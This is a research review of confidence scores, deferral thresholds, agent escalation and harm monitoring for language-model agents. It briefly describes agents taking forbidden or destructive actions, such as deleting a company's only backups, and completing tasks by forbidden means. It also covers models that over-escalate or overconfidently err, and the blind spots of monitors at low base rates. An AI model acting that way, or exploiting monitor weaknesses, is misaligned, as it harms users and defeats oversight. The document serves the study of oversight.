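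They also tried removing the signal, a method called ablation, by replacing the internal state at the line break with an average over many questions. This only partly disrupted the ratings. In another test, they blocked the position where the model writes its rating from drawing on the line break. With a short prompt, this changed about 21% of the ratings, compared with about 10% when they blocked an unimportant token instead. Blocking direct access to the question and answer had no more effect than blocking the unimportant token.

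These results are good evidence that Gemma assesses its answer before anyone asks about it. They don't show that the line break is the only place it stores this assessment, since removing the signal there left most ratings intact. The researchers describe retrieving the stored signal as the dominant mechanism and say others may contribute, but the evidence that the line break dominates is weaker than the evidence that it matters. In the reasoning model Magistral, removing the signal at that position had little effect, apparently because the long reasoning text contained copies of the same information.

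The stored signal is more than a copy of the token probabilities. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while the internal state at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues interpret the signal as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Richer doesn't necessarily mean more accurate, though, since the answer's average logprob had a slightly higher AUROC (0.75) than the ratings (0.71).

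Interventions at the token just before the answer had no effect on the confidence ratings, although interventions at that token did change whether Gemma abstained in the earlier experiment. The signal that affects whether Gemma answers may therefore differ from the one behind its later confidence ratings. If so, training a model to state its confidence accurately won't necessarily make it abstain on the right questions.

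### Inserted words of doubt

Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, edited the text of a model's reasoning instead of its internal state. They let each reasoning model work on a question until it was about to stop thinking, then inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer". The model then continued and either answered or called a tool for help. The text before the inserted sentence was identical in both cases, so differences in behaviour must come from that sentence.

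The experiment covered nine open models from the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families and two sets of questions that require combining several facts. In all 18 combinations of model and question set, the model asked for help more often after a sentence expressing doubt than after one expressing confidence. The median difference was 20.6 percentage points. Two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, showed differences of 53 to 70 points.

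These changes had little to do with whether the model needed help. Saxena and Upadhyay counted a changed decision as appropriate if the model now asked for help with a question it had failed on its own, or now answered a question it had solved. The median share of appropriate changes was 42%, only 2 points higher than if the same number of changes had been spread randomly across the questions. For example, suppose a model would answer 100 questions without help and get 70 right. If words of doubt make it ask for help on 20 random ones, it avoids about 6 errors and asks for help unnecessarily about 14 times.

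Individual models differed from the average. On one of the two sets, the share was 19 points better than chance for Qwen3-4B and 8 points worse than chance for a small Gemma model. When no sentence was inserted, most models asked for help slightly more often on questions they would have failed, by a median of 5.6 points, so their decisions contained some information about their competence.

The result shows that a statement of doubt can strongly influence a model's decision even when it has no connection to the model's competence. The experiment doesn't test whether a model's own doubts are justified, because the researchers supplied the doubt. A low score also doesn't prove that a model has no useful estimate of its ability. A model that always followed the inserted sentence would change every available decision, so its share of appropriate changes would equal chance however good its estimate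 was.

If intervening on an internal signal makes a model abstain, the signal influences abstention, but it may still predict the model's errors poorly, as it did in Gemma. An overseer who reads "I'm not sure" in a model's reasoning can reasonably expect the model to ask for help more often, but needs graded answers to find out whether the doubt is justified.

### One belief behind many answers

Each intervention concerns one kind of behaviour. Smolin and Wilder looked for consistency across many kinds, using the method described earlier, which treats each answer as a noisy measurement of one hidden degree of belief. They asked about 500 cases in each of three domains: kidney disease, the results of social science experiments, and Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a secret opponent.

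For the most capable models, the inferred belief ranked the held-out answers correctly in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons. For these models, a single stated probability retained over 90% of the predictive power of the belief inferred from all the other answers. It was a much poorer summary for weaker models. In this setting, overseers of a capable model could therefore learn most of what its answers reveal about its belief by asking for one probability.

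A stricter test described the same decision in three ways: as an instruction to act if the probability exceeded 20%, as a choice in which missing a case is four times as bad as a false alarm, and as a bet that wins four points or loses one. The threshold is also 20% in the last two, because at probability p, acting is worthwhile when 4p > 1 − p, which means p > 0.2. The strongest models behaved similarly under all three descriptions, but weaker models often required a higher degree of belief to take the bet.

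For capable models, the method also worked on descriptions and domains that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting it, so the hidden number probably doesn't just summarize the quirks of particular prompts. Smolin and Wilder think weaker models could still have degrees of belief but would convert them into numbers and choices less consistently. People can be inconsistent in the same way. Someone who calls an event 60% likely may still refuse a favourable bet on it.

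Smolin and Wilder found no detectable improvement from adding a second hidden number to the first, whereas token-based and stated confidence carried different information in the abstention experiment. These results may be compatible, because Smolin and Wilder studied beliefs about outside events, such as whether a patient is ill, while the abstention experiment concerned the model's confidence in its own answer. A model could use one estimate for the patient's illness and several signals to judge its own reliability.

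Successful prediction also doesn't show that a stored belief causes the answers. Every prompt about a patient contains the same medical facts, so a model that recalculated the risk each time would be just as predictable. This doesn't matter to interpretationists, who attribute beliefs to any system whose behavior those beliefs best explain. Anyone who thinks of a belief as an internal state needs another experiment, in which researchers alter the model's internal estimate of one patient's risk and check whether its probabilities, decisions and bets all change to match.

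## Experiments on deferring uncertain cases to a person or a stronger model

Whatever a confidence score means, an overseer can act on the model's answer if the score is high enough and otherwise defer the case to a person or a stronger model. The best threshold depends on the harm from errors, the burden of deferrals, and how often answers with a given score are right.

### The cost threshold

Suppose a wrong answer costs $100 and a deferral costs $5 of a reviewer's time, and the reviewer always gets the case right. If an answer has a chance p of being right, acting on it costs (1 − p) × $100 on average. This is less than $5 when p is above 0.95. In general,

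act when p > 1 − (cost of deferral / cost of error)

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove in *Act or Escalate?* that this threshold minimizes expected cost if confidence is perfectly calibrated. Kalai and colleagues' penalty rule for abstaining, described earlier, is a special case.

Suppose answers marked 0.96 are right only 80% of the time. The rule acts on all of them, at an average cost of $20 each, when deferring them would have cost $5 each. If every score is 16 points too high, a rule that acts on scores above 0.95 acts on any answer whose true chance of being right is above 0.79. Scores that are too low also waste money by causing unnecessary deferrals, but at most $5 each in this example.

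Reviewers and stronger models also make mistakes. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the confidence threshold below which a model should defer to a helper who is right with probability q. Deferring costs $5 + (1 − q) × $100 on average, so the threshold falls to q − 0.05, or 0.85 for a helper who is right 90% of the time.

This assumes that the helper is equally reliable on every case. If a reviewer gets only 60% of the hardest cases right, the threshold for those cases is 0.55, so acting on a model's answer with a 70% chance of being right is better than deferring it. A rule that defers the most uncertain cases would wrongly defer such answers.

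### Risk and coverage

An overseer can set a threshold without treating the raw scores as probabilities. Suppose a team grades 1,000 answers from an overconfident model and tries several thresholds, with the same costs as before. Coverage is the share of cases the system handles itself, and risk is the share of those cases it gets wrong.

| Lowest score the system acts on | Coverage | Risk | Average cost per case |
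|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 40% | 2% | $3.80 |
| 0.95 | 70% | 5% | $5.00 |
| 0.80 | 90% | 11% | $10.40 |
| Any score | 100% | 16% | $16.00 |

A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. If the scores rank answers well, risk stays low until coverage is high. If they don't separate right answers from wrong ones at all, the curve is flat, here at 16%.

Taking the scores at face value and acting on answers above 0.95 costs as much as deferring every case. The graded answers show that a cut-off of 0.99 is better, even though the scores are miscalibrated. The 300 answers with scores between 0.95 and 0.99 include 27 errors, so acting on them costs an average of $9 each. This higher error rate isn't visible in the 5% risk at the 0.95 cut-off, which averages these answers with 400 better ones. To minimize cost, an overseer therefore needs the error rate just above the cut-off as well as the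 average over everything the system handles.

*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) proves that recalibrating with a strictly increasing correction leaves the curve unchanged, because the answers above any cut-off on the new scale are also the answers above some cut-off on the old one. Recalibration makes it possible to derive the cut-off from how much worse an error is than a deferral, but it doesn't increase the number of cases the model can safely handle.

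Shen tested the stated confidence of eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and on TruthfulQA. AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.66. For Gemma3-1B on the science questions, a correction fitted to 200 graded answers reduced ECE from 0.687 to 0.030, but the AUROC was 0.516, barely better than guessing.

Other scores can give a better curve. Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HARISSA*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models so that a probe on the internal state at the end of an answer predicts whether the answer is correct. They compared it with the probability of the whole answer, the gap between the two most probable options and a trained confidence token. In five of six comparisons, the probe left fewer wrong answers than the other scores when the system deferred the same share of cases. They trained and tested the probe on the same kinds of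 questions, so its advantage may shrink on other kinds.

Their system can also give a doubtful question more computation before it involves a person. On a single device, it answers directly and reasons at length only if the probes predict that the direct answer is wrong. Averaged over three sets of questions, this was 2.7 times faster than reasoning at length about every question, and accuracy was 0.8 points lower.

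### Certified thresholds

A threshold that looks safe on a few hundred graded answers may just have been lucky. Certification methods allow for this by adding a margin. Shen's method has five steps:

1. Grade the model's answers to 200 questions of the kind it will face in use.
2. Treat each distinct confidence value as a candidate threshold. There were about 20 per model and task.
3. For each candidate, count the answers at or above it (n) and the errors among them (k).
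4. Calculate the Clopper–Pearson upper bound. This is the highest true error rate at which k or fewer errors in n answers would still have a probability of 0.05/20, or 0.0025.
5. Choose the lowest candidate whose bound is within the error budget. If there is none, defer everything.

Step 4 must divide by 20 because each additional candidate is another chance for a lucky result. If a candidate has 15 errors in 150 answers, its observed error rate is 10%, but the bound is about 19%, so it meets a budget of 20% but not one of 10%. Even with no errors in 200 answers, the bound is 3%. Certifying an error rate of 1% would take at least 597 answers without an error.

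The guarantee covers the average error rate among future answers above the threshold. In at least 95% of calibration samples, the procedure either selects a threshold that keeps this rate within the budget or defers everything. The guarantee doesn't cover any single answer or type of question. In the earlier example of film and tax questions, where 90% of answers were right overall, a system could meet a 10% budget while getting 24% of the tax questions wrong.

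Conformal prediction, a related method, produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. The system can defer when the set is too large. The guaranteed rate is also an average over cases.

With a budget of 20%, Shen's method certified a threshold for only 3 of the 22 combinations of model and task, and with a budget of 10% it certified none.

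| Model and task | Errors with no deferral | Coverage at the certified threshold | Errors at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, science | 8.2% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 12.1% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 21.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

In the two science cases, the model met the budget without deferring any questions, so the certificate mostly confirmed its accuracy. Deferral brought the error rate from above the budget to below it only on TruthfulQA, where more than half the questions had to go to a person. The lack of a certificate doesn't prove that a model is unsafe. Gemma3-12B got 89.2% of the science test questions right, well within the budget, but received no certified threshold.

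The guarantee holds only if future questions come from the same source as the graded ones, because the bound treats both as random draws from that source. Shen tested a change of source by choosing thresholds on the science questions and applying them to TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded the 20% budget, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Recalibrating on TruthfulQA reduced Gemma3-12B's excess from 12.6 points to 0.9, but Llama3.1-8B's stayed near 30 because its scores ranked the answers poorly. A new model version, a changed prompt or a different mix of users could break the guarantee in the same way, so overseers need to keep grading a sample of the answers the system acts on.

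### Whether models escalate when they should

In these methods, separate software compares the score with the threshold. But an agent (a model that takes actions such as running code or sending messages) often decides for itself whether to continue or ask someone.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this decision in eight models. The tasks came from records of human behaviour, such as whether a guest cancelled a hotel booking or a lender approved a loan. Each prompt stated how accurate a simple rule was for similar cases, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. The researchers used these choices to estimate each model's implicit threshold, the stated accuracy at which it would escalate half the time.

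The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. On the fitted line, Llama and Mixtral would escalate more than half the time even if the rule were always right. Model size didn't predict the threshold. No threshold was wrong in itself, because these prompts didn't specify how bad an error was compared with a deferral. But GPT-5-mini's 53% makes sense if an error is about twice as bad as a deferral, and GPT-5-nano's 91% if it is about eleven times as bad. A company that switched between these two models would change its escalation policy considerably, perhaps without noticing.

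The researchers also removed the accuracy statement and used each model's escalation rate to infer its implicit estimate of its own accuracy. For GPT-5-mini, this estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it was up to 38 points too low for some loan cases and up to 27 points too high for some cases about toxic comments.

Next, they told two models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, so a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. The table shows the share of decisions that followed this rule.

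| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Fine-tuning worked better than prompting. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples showing how to take the accuracy from the prompt, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error, and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The model then made the right choice almost every time, including on film recommendations, which weren't in its training data.

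When the prompt didn't state the model's accuracy, only about 84% of its decisions were right, and only 48% to 68% were right at the 4-to-1 cost ratio. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%. Training had taught it the decision rule but not how to estimate its own chance of being right, and in most real deployments nobody can supply that number in the prompt.

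### Asking for help at a guaranteed loss

A model can also mishandle the penalty for deferring when the best choice doesn't depend on its own accuracy. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models that could either answer multiple-choice questions themselves or consult an expert for a deduction in points. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0, whoever gave it. At the largest deduction, even a right answer from the expert scored −0.5 or less, so a model always did better by answering itself, even wrongly. The models still consulted the expert in 20.8% to 94.1% of trials. In a wider comparison of 46 models, 16 did so more than half the time.

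The expert's reliability also had little effect on how often the models asked for help. When consulting was free, raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95% should have increased the request rate by 42 to 72 percentage points, given the models' measured confidence. The actual changes were between −4 and +6 points. All seven models did ask for help more often on questions where they were less confident. This fits the finding by Kumaran and colleagues that confidence influences abstention, but a good decision also depends on the expert's reliability and the price of consulting.

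Misreading the numbers doesn't explain the failure, since the models could almost always identify the larger of two numbers. But when given the accuracies and the fee in a purely numerical task, they chose the better action only 58.5% to 69.0% of the time. Giving them both expected scores raised this to between 83.4% and 99.7%, but adding such scores to real science questions made the models' own answers less accurate, by up to 36 percentage points. The seven models ran with reasoning turned off, and the results for GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-9B suggest that reasoning would help.

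Fine-tuning reduced the points lost through bad choices by 59% to 87%. It also made the models' choices less consistent across situations where consulting had the same expected score.

A simpler remedy is to have software make the decision instead of the model. In a further experiment with trivia questions, the researchers collected answers from eight models and from a stronger one, Qwen3-32B, which served as the expert. Software then chose between each model's answer and the expert's by comparing that model's calibrated confidence with the expert's accuracy minus the fee. This scored 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than letting the models choose between the same answers.

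The software did just as well when it used a single accuracy figure for each model instead of the model's confidence in each answer, so the whole gain came from applying the costs correctly. A confidence score is worth testing against a single accuracy figure before anyone builds a system around it.

### Errors over many steps

An agent may take dozens of steps to complete a task, and small risks add up. If each of 20 steps has a 95% chance of success, given that all the earlier ones succeeded, the chance that all 20 succeed is only 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

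That calculation needs each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded, which separate confidence scores for each step don't provide. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two steps whose success depends on one coin toss, so each has a 50% chance. If both steps succeed on heads, the whole task also has a 50% chance. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the task always fails. A confidence of 50% in each step is perfectly calibrated in both cases, but multiplying the two gives an incorrect 25% for the whole task.

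Guarantees for single steps have the same weakness. If each of 20 steps has at most a 1% chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the task could be as high as 20% without further assumptions.

An agent can also be confident in each step of a plan that fails. Suppose it has to book a hotel for 12 May but misreads the date as 12 June. It can confidently search for rooms in June, pick a suitable one and enter the payment details, because each step makes sense given the misread date, but it will book the wrong night.

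Lin and colleagues measured such failures in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, with a limit of 50 steps. At every step, the agent stated its confidence in the action and its estimated chance of completing the whole task. A planner built into the simulation calculated how many steps remained, and an action counted as an error if it increased that number.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
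|---|---|---|
| Share of all attempts that succeeded | 51% | 32% |
| Average position of the first error | 35% of the way through | 20% of the way through |
| Stated confidence in that action | 86% | 84% |
| Share of attempts with an error that still succeeded | 10% | 8% |
| Estimated minus actual success rate, steps 1–10 | −12 points | +30 points |
| Estimated minus actual success rate, steps 41–50 | +42 points | +83 points |

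In about 60% of the attempts with an error, the agent got back to where it had been before the mistake, but then usually ran out of steps. Harder tasks probably cause both more errors and more failures, so the low success rates aren't entirely due to the first error. Even so, a monitor that looked for low confidence would have missed most of these errors when they happened.

Both models became far too optimistic about the task as the limit approached. Their confidence in single steps was too low on average throughout, so neither number could be used to correct the other. In a shorter experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered questions by searching for information. It succeeded more often than the smaller Qwen model on the same questions but was overconfident about the outcome at every step.

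An agent that is still searching at step 45 of 50 will probably fail. In ALFWorld, a simple statistical model that used only the step number predicted success with an AUROC of 0.76 for Qwen, compared with 0.53 for the agent's own estimate. Llama's own estimate had an AUROC of 0.29, so it was more likely to fail when it was more confident. Gemini's estimates, however, ranked attempts better than the step number did. Developers therefore have to test, for each agent and task, whether stated confidence adds anything to the step number.

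### Deferring single steps to a larger model

A system can also defer only the uncertain steps of a task. In *ReDAct*, Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026) had a smaller model propose each action and calculated the action's perplexity, a measure of uncertainty based on the average logprob of its tokens. If the perplexity was above a threshold, a larger model chose the action instead. They used 100 practice attempts to set the threshold so that the larger model would choose about five actions per attempt.

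The table gives the results for Qwen3-80B with GPT-5.2 as the larger model, on 400 ALFWorld tasks and 200 tasks in MiniGrid, a simulated grid with a locked door. The costs are totals for the 400 ALFWorld tasks.

| System | Success, ALFWorld | Success, MiniGrid | Cost, ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | 85.5% | $9.22 |
| Random steps deferred | 77.0% | 93.0% | $14.15 |
| Uncertain steps deferred | 80.8% | 95.0% | $16.25 |
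| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | 99.0% | About $45 |

In ALFWorld, deferring about 15% of the steps matched GPT-5.2's success rate at just over a third of the cost. In MiniGrid, GPT-5.2 alone was still better. Much of the benefit came from using the larger model some of the time, since deferring random steps achieved about 70% of the improvement in ALFWorld. Choosing steps by perplexity did 3.8 points better there than choosing at random. That difference is not much larger than the statistical uncertainty, although perplexity was also at least as good as random choice in the other combinations of models.

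In ALFWorld, the calls to the larger model came mostly late in an attempt. Piatrashyn and colleagues explain that the small model becomes more uncertain as it continues with a bad plan. By then, some of the damage may be irreversible. *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (2026) points out that the threshold also has no guarantee, and proposes a method that has one. The threshold reflects the situations the small model reached in the practice attempts, where it worked alone. Once the larger model takes over some steps, later situations are different, so even the number of calls can miss its target.

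The value of deferring depends on its timing as well as the risk of failure. Lin and colleagues recommend estimating the intervention advantage, which is the expected outcome if someone steps in now minus the expected outcome if the agent continues. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an email is addressed to the wrong person, which would cost $100. A $5 check before sending saves a net $25 on average. After sending, the chance of a wrong address is still 30%, but the check saves nothing. Opening the wrong file does little harm at any point, because the agent can close it.

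Shaikh treats the choice of when to hand over as an optimal stopping problem. Waiting gives the system more evidence about whether the agent will succeed, but every further step costs money. Under simplifying assumptions, the best policy is to hand over when the estimated chance of success falls below a threshold that changes from step to step. Shaikh also proves a limit on how much worse the policy can do with an imperfect estimate, and this limit depends on how well calibrated the estimate is. In a small test with two code-writing models, handing over partway through an answer gave better results for the same cost than deciding after the answer was complete. The test used one fixed threshold, so it supports handing over early but not changing the threshold from step to step.

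## Monitoring: rare events, limited review and access to the numbers

A model can be highly confident in an action its users would forbid. For example, an agent that frees up disk space by deleting a company's only backups may assign every token of the delete command a probability near 1 and correctly predict that the command will work. Neither the token probabilities nor the prediction shows how likely the users are to accept the deletion. To estimate that, an overseer needs a monitor, a separate system that scores the agent's outputs or actions for error or harm.

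The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, writes in its *Technical primer* (2026) that monitoring can detect mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. The acting model's uncertainty is mainly relevant to mistakes, and it does not reveal those the model makes confidently, like the hotel booking for the wrong month. Lin and colleagues add that some uncertainty comes from unreliable tools and changing environments, and that examining the model cannot measure this uncertainty. A monitor can look for all of these problems, but harmful actions are usually rare, which changes what the monitor's scores mean.

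### Uncertainty as a reason to escalate

For ordinary task failures, the acting model's uncertainty does help. Wang, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, studied agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface. A small open model starts each task, and the system hands over to Claude Opus 5 if the small model seems likely to fail. To estimate this, the researchers first ran the small model on practice tasks and recorded its internal state before each task and after each action. The system then scores a new state by

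u = (distance to the average state in successes)² − (distance to the average state in failures)²

A high u means the state looks more like past failures. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks.

| System | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Small model alone | 37.4% |
| Random 64% of tasks escalated | 61.7% |
| Escalation by uncertainty | 67.9% |
| Escalation by uncertainty, plus checks on Opus 5 after the handover | 73.7% |
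| Opus 5 alone | 72.9% |

Across four small models, the full system beat random escalation by 6.6 to 11.9 points at matched escalation rates. For Qwen3.5, about half of the 11.9-point advantage came from the later checks, which leaves roughly 6 points for choosing what to escalate and when. On the tasks that the system escalated most often, shuffling the timing of the handover reduced success from 64.6% to 60.4% and raised the cost per task from $0.67 to $0.79.

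While a task was running, token probabilities predicted failure about as well as guessing. The best of several measures based on them had an AUROC of 0.49 for one model and 0.54 for another. Internal states did only a little better, at 0.61 and 0.58. Before the first action, token probabilities predicted failure better than internal states for one of these models (0.67 versus 0.60) and worse for the other (0.58 versus 0.75).

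This kind of score can't replace a harm monitor, however accurate it is, because it depends only on whether the practice tasks succeeded. An agent that completed a task by forbidden means would count as a success.

### One harmful action in ten thousand

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones.

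| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts are real, or 0.9%. The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of harm before the alert by the ratio of the two flagging rates:

odds after an alert = (100 / 999,900) × (0.90 / 0.01) ≈ 0.009

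Catching all 100 harmful actions would barely raise the share of alerts that are real, to 1.0%. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% instead would raise it to 47%. When events are rare, the false-alarm rate therefore affects how likely an alert is to be real far more than the detection rate does.

A monitor with these error rates can still be worth having. It lets reviewers find 90 of the 100 harmful actions by checking about 1% of all actions. Finding each one takes 112 reviews on average, so at $5 per review, checking every alert pays off if a harmful action costs more than about $560.

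Monitors often produce a score instead of a yes or no, and developers often calibrate the score on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless actions. On such a set, half the actions that score 0.5 are harmful. Because the two groups are equal in size, a harmful action is as likely to score 0.5 as a harmless one, so a score of 0.5 is no evidence either way. Among the company's million actions, the probability that an action with this score is harmful is therefore the base rate, 0.0001.

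Other scores need the same correction. If s is the score and π the share of harmful actions in use, the probability of harm p satisfies

p / (1 − p) = s / (1 − s) × π / (1 − π)

| Score calibrated on a half-harmful test set | Probability of harm when 1 action in 10,000 is harmful |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 0.09% |
| 0.99 | 1.0% |
| 0.999 | 9.1% |
| 0.9999 | 50% |

The correction assumes that harmful actions get the same range of scores in use as in the test set, and that harmless actions do too. It also requires the base rate, which is hard to estimate for rare events. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a team that checks 10,000 random actions will find no harmful ones more than a third of the time.

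A monitor can do well on common measures of quality and still be of little use when harm is rare. AUROC measures how often a monitor scores a random harmful action above a random harmless one, so it is the same whether harm makes up half of all actions or one in ten thousand. Calibration error can also be misleading. If one action in ten thousand is harmful, a monitor that gave every action a probability of 0.0001 would be perfectly calibrated, but like the earlier model that gave every answer 70%, it couldn't tell one case from another. Overseers should instead estimate how many alerts a monitor would raise at the expected base rate, and how many of those would be real.

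### Spending a fixed review budget

At five minutes each, 10,089 alerts would take about 840 hours to review. If the team has less time than that, the obvious policy is to start with the highest risk. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that this can waste reviewers' time, because some errors are much easier to correct than others. One answer may look very suspicious but require a reviewer to work out what a study really covered, while a slightly less suspicious one contains a wrong number that the reviewer can correct from a table. They propose ranking answers by

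review value = risk × ease of correction × impact / cost of review

The researchers tested this on 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. They had deliberately introduced errors into half the answers. The table shows what happens when reviewers can check 144 answers, or 20%.

| Order of review | Wrong answers not reviewed | Wrong answers not corrected |
|---|---|---|
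| Random | 80.0% | 91.1% |
| Highest risk first | 60.5% | 88.1% |
| Highest review value first | 60.0% | 71.6% |
| Best possible for corrections | 60.0% | 60.0% |

There were 360 wrong answers and only 144 reviews, so at least 60% of the wrong answers had to go unreviewed. Both rankings found about as many errors as that limit allowed, but about 102 of the errors near the top of the review-value queue were correctable, compared with 43 near the top of the risk queue.

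Despite this improvement, the review-value ranking did worse than the risk ranking when the researchers weighted errors by their impact, leaving 67% of the total unreviewed compared with 55%. In one run that they broke down by type of error, the review-value ranking missed every answer that overstated the scope of the evidence, because those were the hardest to correct.

The result also depends on the ratings for ease of correction, which the researchers set by hand. When they raised the two components of this rating by 0.2, the advantage disappeared. It persisted when they reduced the share of wrong answers to 5%, but that is still 500 times the rate of harm in the earlier example.

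How easy an action is to correct seems a doubtful reason to move it down the queue when monitoring for harm. Park and colleagues give no credit for rejecting an answer without correcting it, but someone reviewing a harmful action can often block it. The severity of the possible harm is a better reason to depart from a ranking by probability. A 1% chance that an agent is about to delete the backups deserves attention before a 20% chance that it is about to misspell a customer's name.

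### Model judges that escalate

Another way to save reviewers' time is to have models review cases first and send people only those the models are unsure about. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested this on model judges, which read two responses to a request and predict which one people would prefer. The judges were overconfident. On one dataset, GPT-4-turbo agreed with the human majority 72% of the time, but its token probabilities and its stated confidence both had an ECE of about 0.22, with AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.55 respectively.

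The researchers got a better score by simulating several human annotators. They prompted the judge five times, each time with five example judgments from a different person, and averaged the probabilities it gave to each response. If the simulated annotators disagree, the average is close to 50%. The method reduced the ECE to 0.10 and raised the AUROC to 0.72. Much of the benefit doesn't depend on imitating individuals, since examples labelled with the majority's preference worked nearly as well.

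They then arranged three judges in a cascade. Mistral-7B, the cheapest, goes first. If its confidence is below a threshold, the pair goes to GPT-3.5, and if GPT-3.5 isn't confident enough, to GPT-4. If GPT-4 isn't confident enough either, the system gives no verdict. The researchers set each threshold much as Shen does, but they test the candidate thresholds from the strictest down and stop at the first one that fails. Because the order is fixed, they don't have to divide the allowance for bad luck among the candidates.

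The table gives results for real conversations with chatbots, where the target was 85% agreement with people. The researchers repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data.

| System | Pairs judged | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 judges when its score is at least 0.85 | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| Cascade with calibrated thresholds | 63.2% | 91.0% |

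The cascade used GPT-4 for less than a fifth of its verdicts. The pairs it left without a verdict were also harder for people. In a sample, an average of 82% of annotators agreed with the majority on those pairs, compared with 90% on the pairs it judged. The target also held in over 90% of runs when the test and calibration responses came from different models. That change is milder than Shen's switch from science questions to common misconceptions.

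The same guarantee would be nearly useless for rare harm. A judge that called all of the company's million actions harmless would agree with a perfect reviewer on 99.99% of them while missing every harmful one. A harm monitor needs a separate bound on the share of harmful actions it misses, and this requires harmful examples. If a monitor catches every one of 59 randomly chosen harmful actions, its miss rate is below 5% with 95% confidence. But at the company's base rate, finding 59 would mean checking about 590,000 random actions. Developers therefore have to construct harmful examples, and the bound applies to real harm only if the constructed examples resemble it.

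### Who can see token probabilities

Jung and colleagues compute their score by averaging token probabilities, which many users of the leading commercial models can no longer get. Developers can read the probabilities of their own models, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can read that model's probabilities. Everyone else gets only what the provider's interface returns.

OpenAI's developer reference still lists an option for returning logprobs, but for GPT-5.4 OpenAI supports it only when reasoning is off. The page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five levels of reasoning, from low to max, and no way to turn reasoning off. According to OpenAI's guide, GPT-6.1 Sol can't run without reasoning either, while GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can. If the rule for GPT-5.4 still applies, Astra's logprobs are unavailable, and a comparison by the vendor EvoLink does list requests for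 them as rejected.

Even when an interface supports logprobs, they may not be available for monitoring. The OpenAI forum post *GPT-5.1/5.2* describes a developer's attempt to use logprobs as confidence scores for classification labels. The interface returned them for ordinary text but returned an empty list when the developer required a fixed format, which is the form a monitor's output would normally take.

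Google has also reduced access to logprobs. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced logprobs for Gemini models on Google's cloud platform. In 2026, developers reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests that had worked before now failed with an error that the model didn't support logprobs. A reply on Google's developer forum to J_Kvt's *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* describes this as intended for all 3.X models. J_Kvt could still get logprobs from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

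These restrictions matter most to outsiders who want to gauge the acting model's uncertainty, because only that model's provider can supply its token probabilities. A monitor's score can come from any model, so an overseer can use an open-weight monitor to watch a closed agent. Losing access to token probabilities matters less for reasoning models, because the probability of their final answer was the weakest of the scores that Zollo and colleagues compared.

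### What repeated sampling costs

Without token probabilities, an overseer can ask the monitor for a verdict several times and count how often the verdict is "harmful". The pricing site LLM Reference lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, a check with 5,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens would cost 7.5 cents. Checking a million actions would cost $75,000 with one check each and $750,000 with ten. Discounts for repeated input would reduce the cost of ten checks per action, but the output alone would still cost $250,000.

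A cheaper policy is to check every action once and recheck only those that are flagged. With 10,089 alerts, rechecking each one ten times would add about $7,600. Rechecking can remove false alarms, but it can't catch the ten harmful actions that the first check missed.

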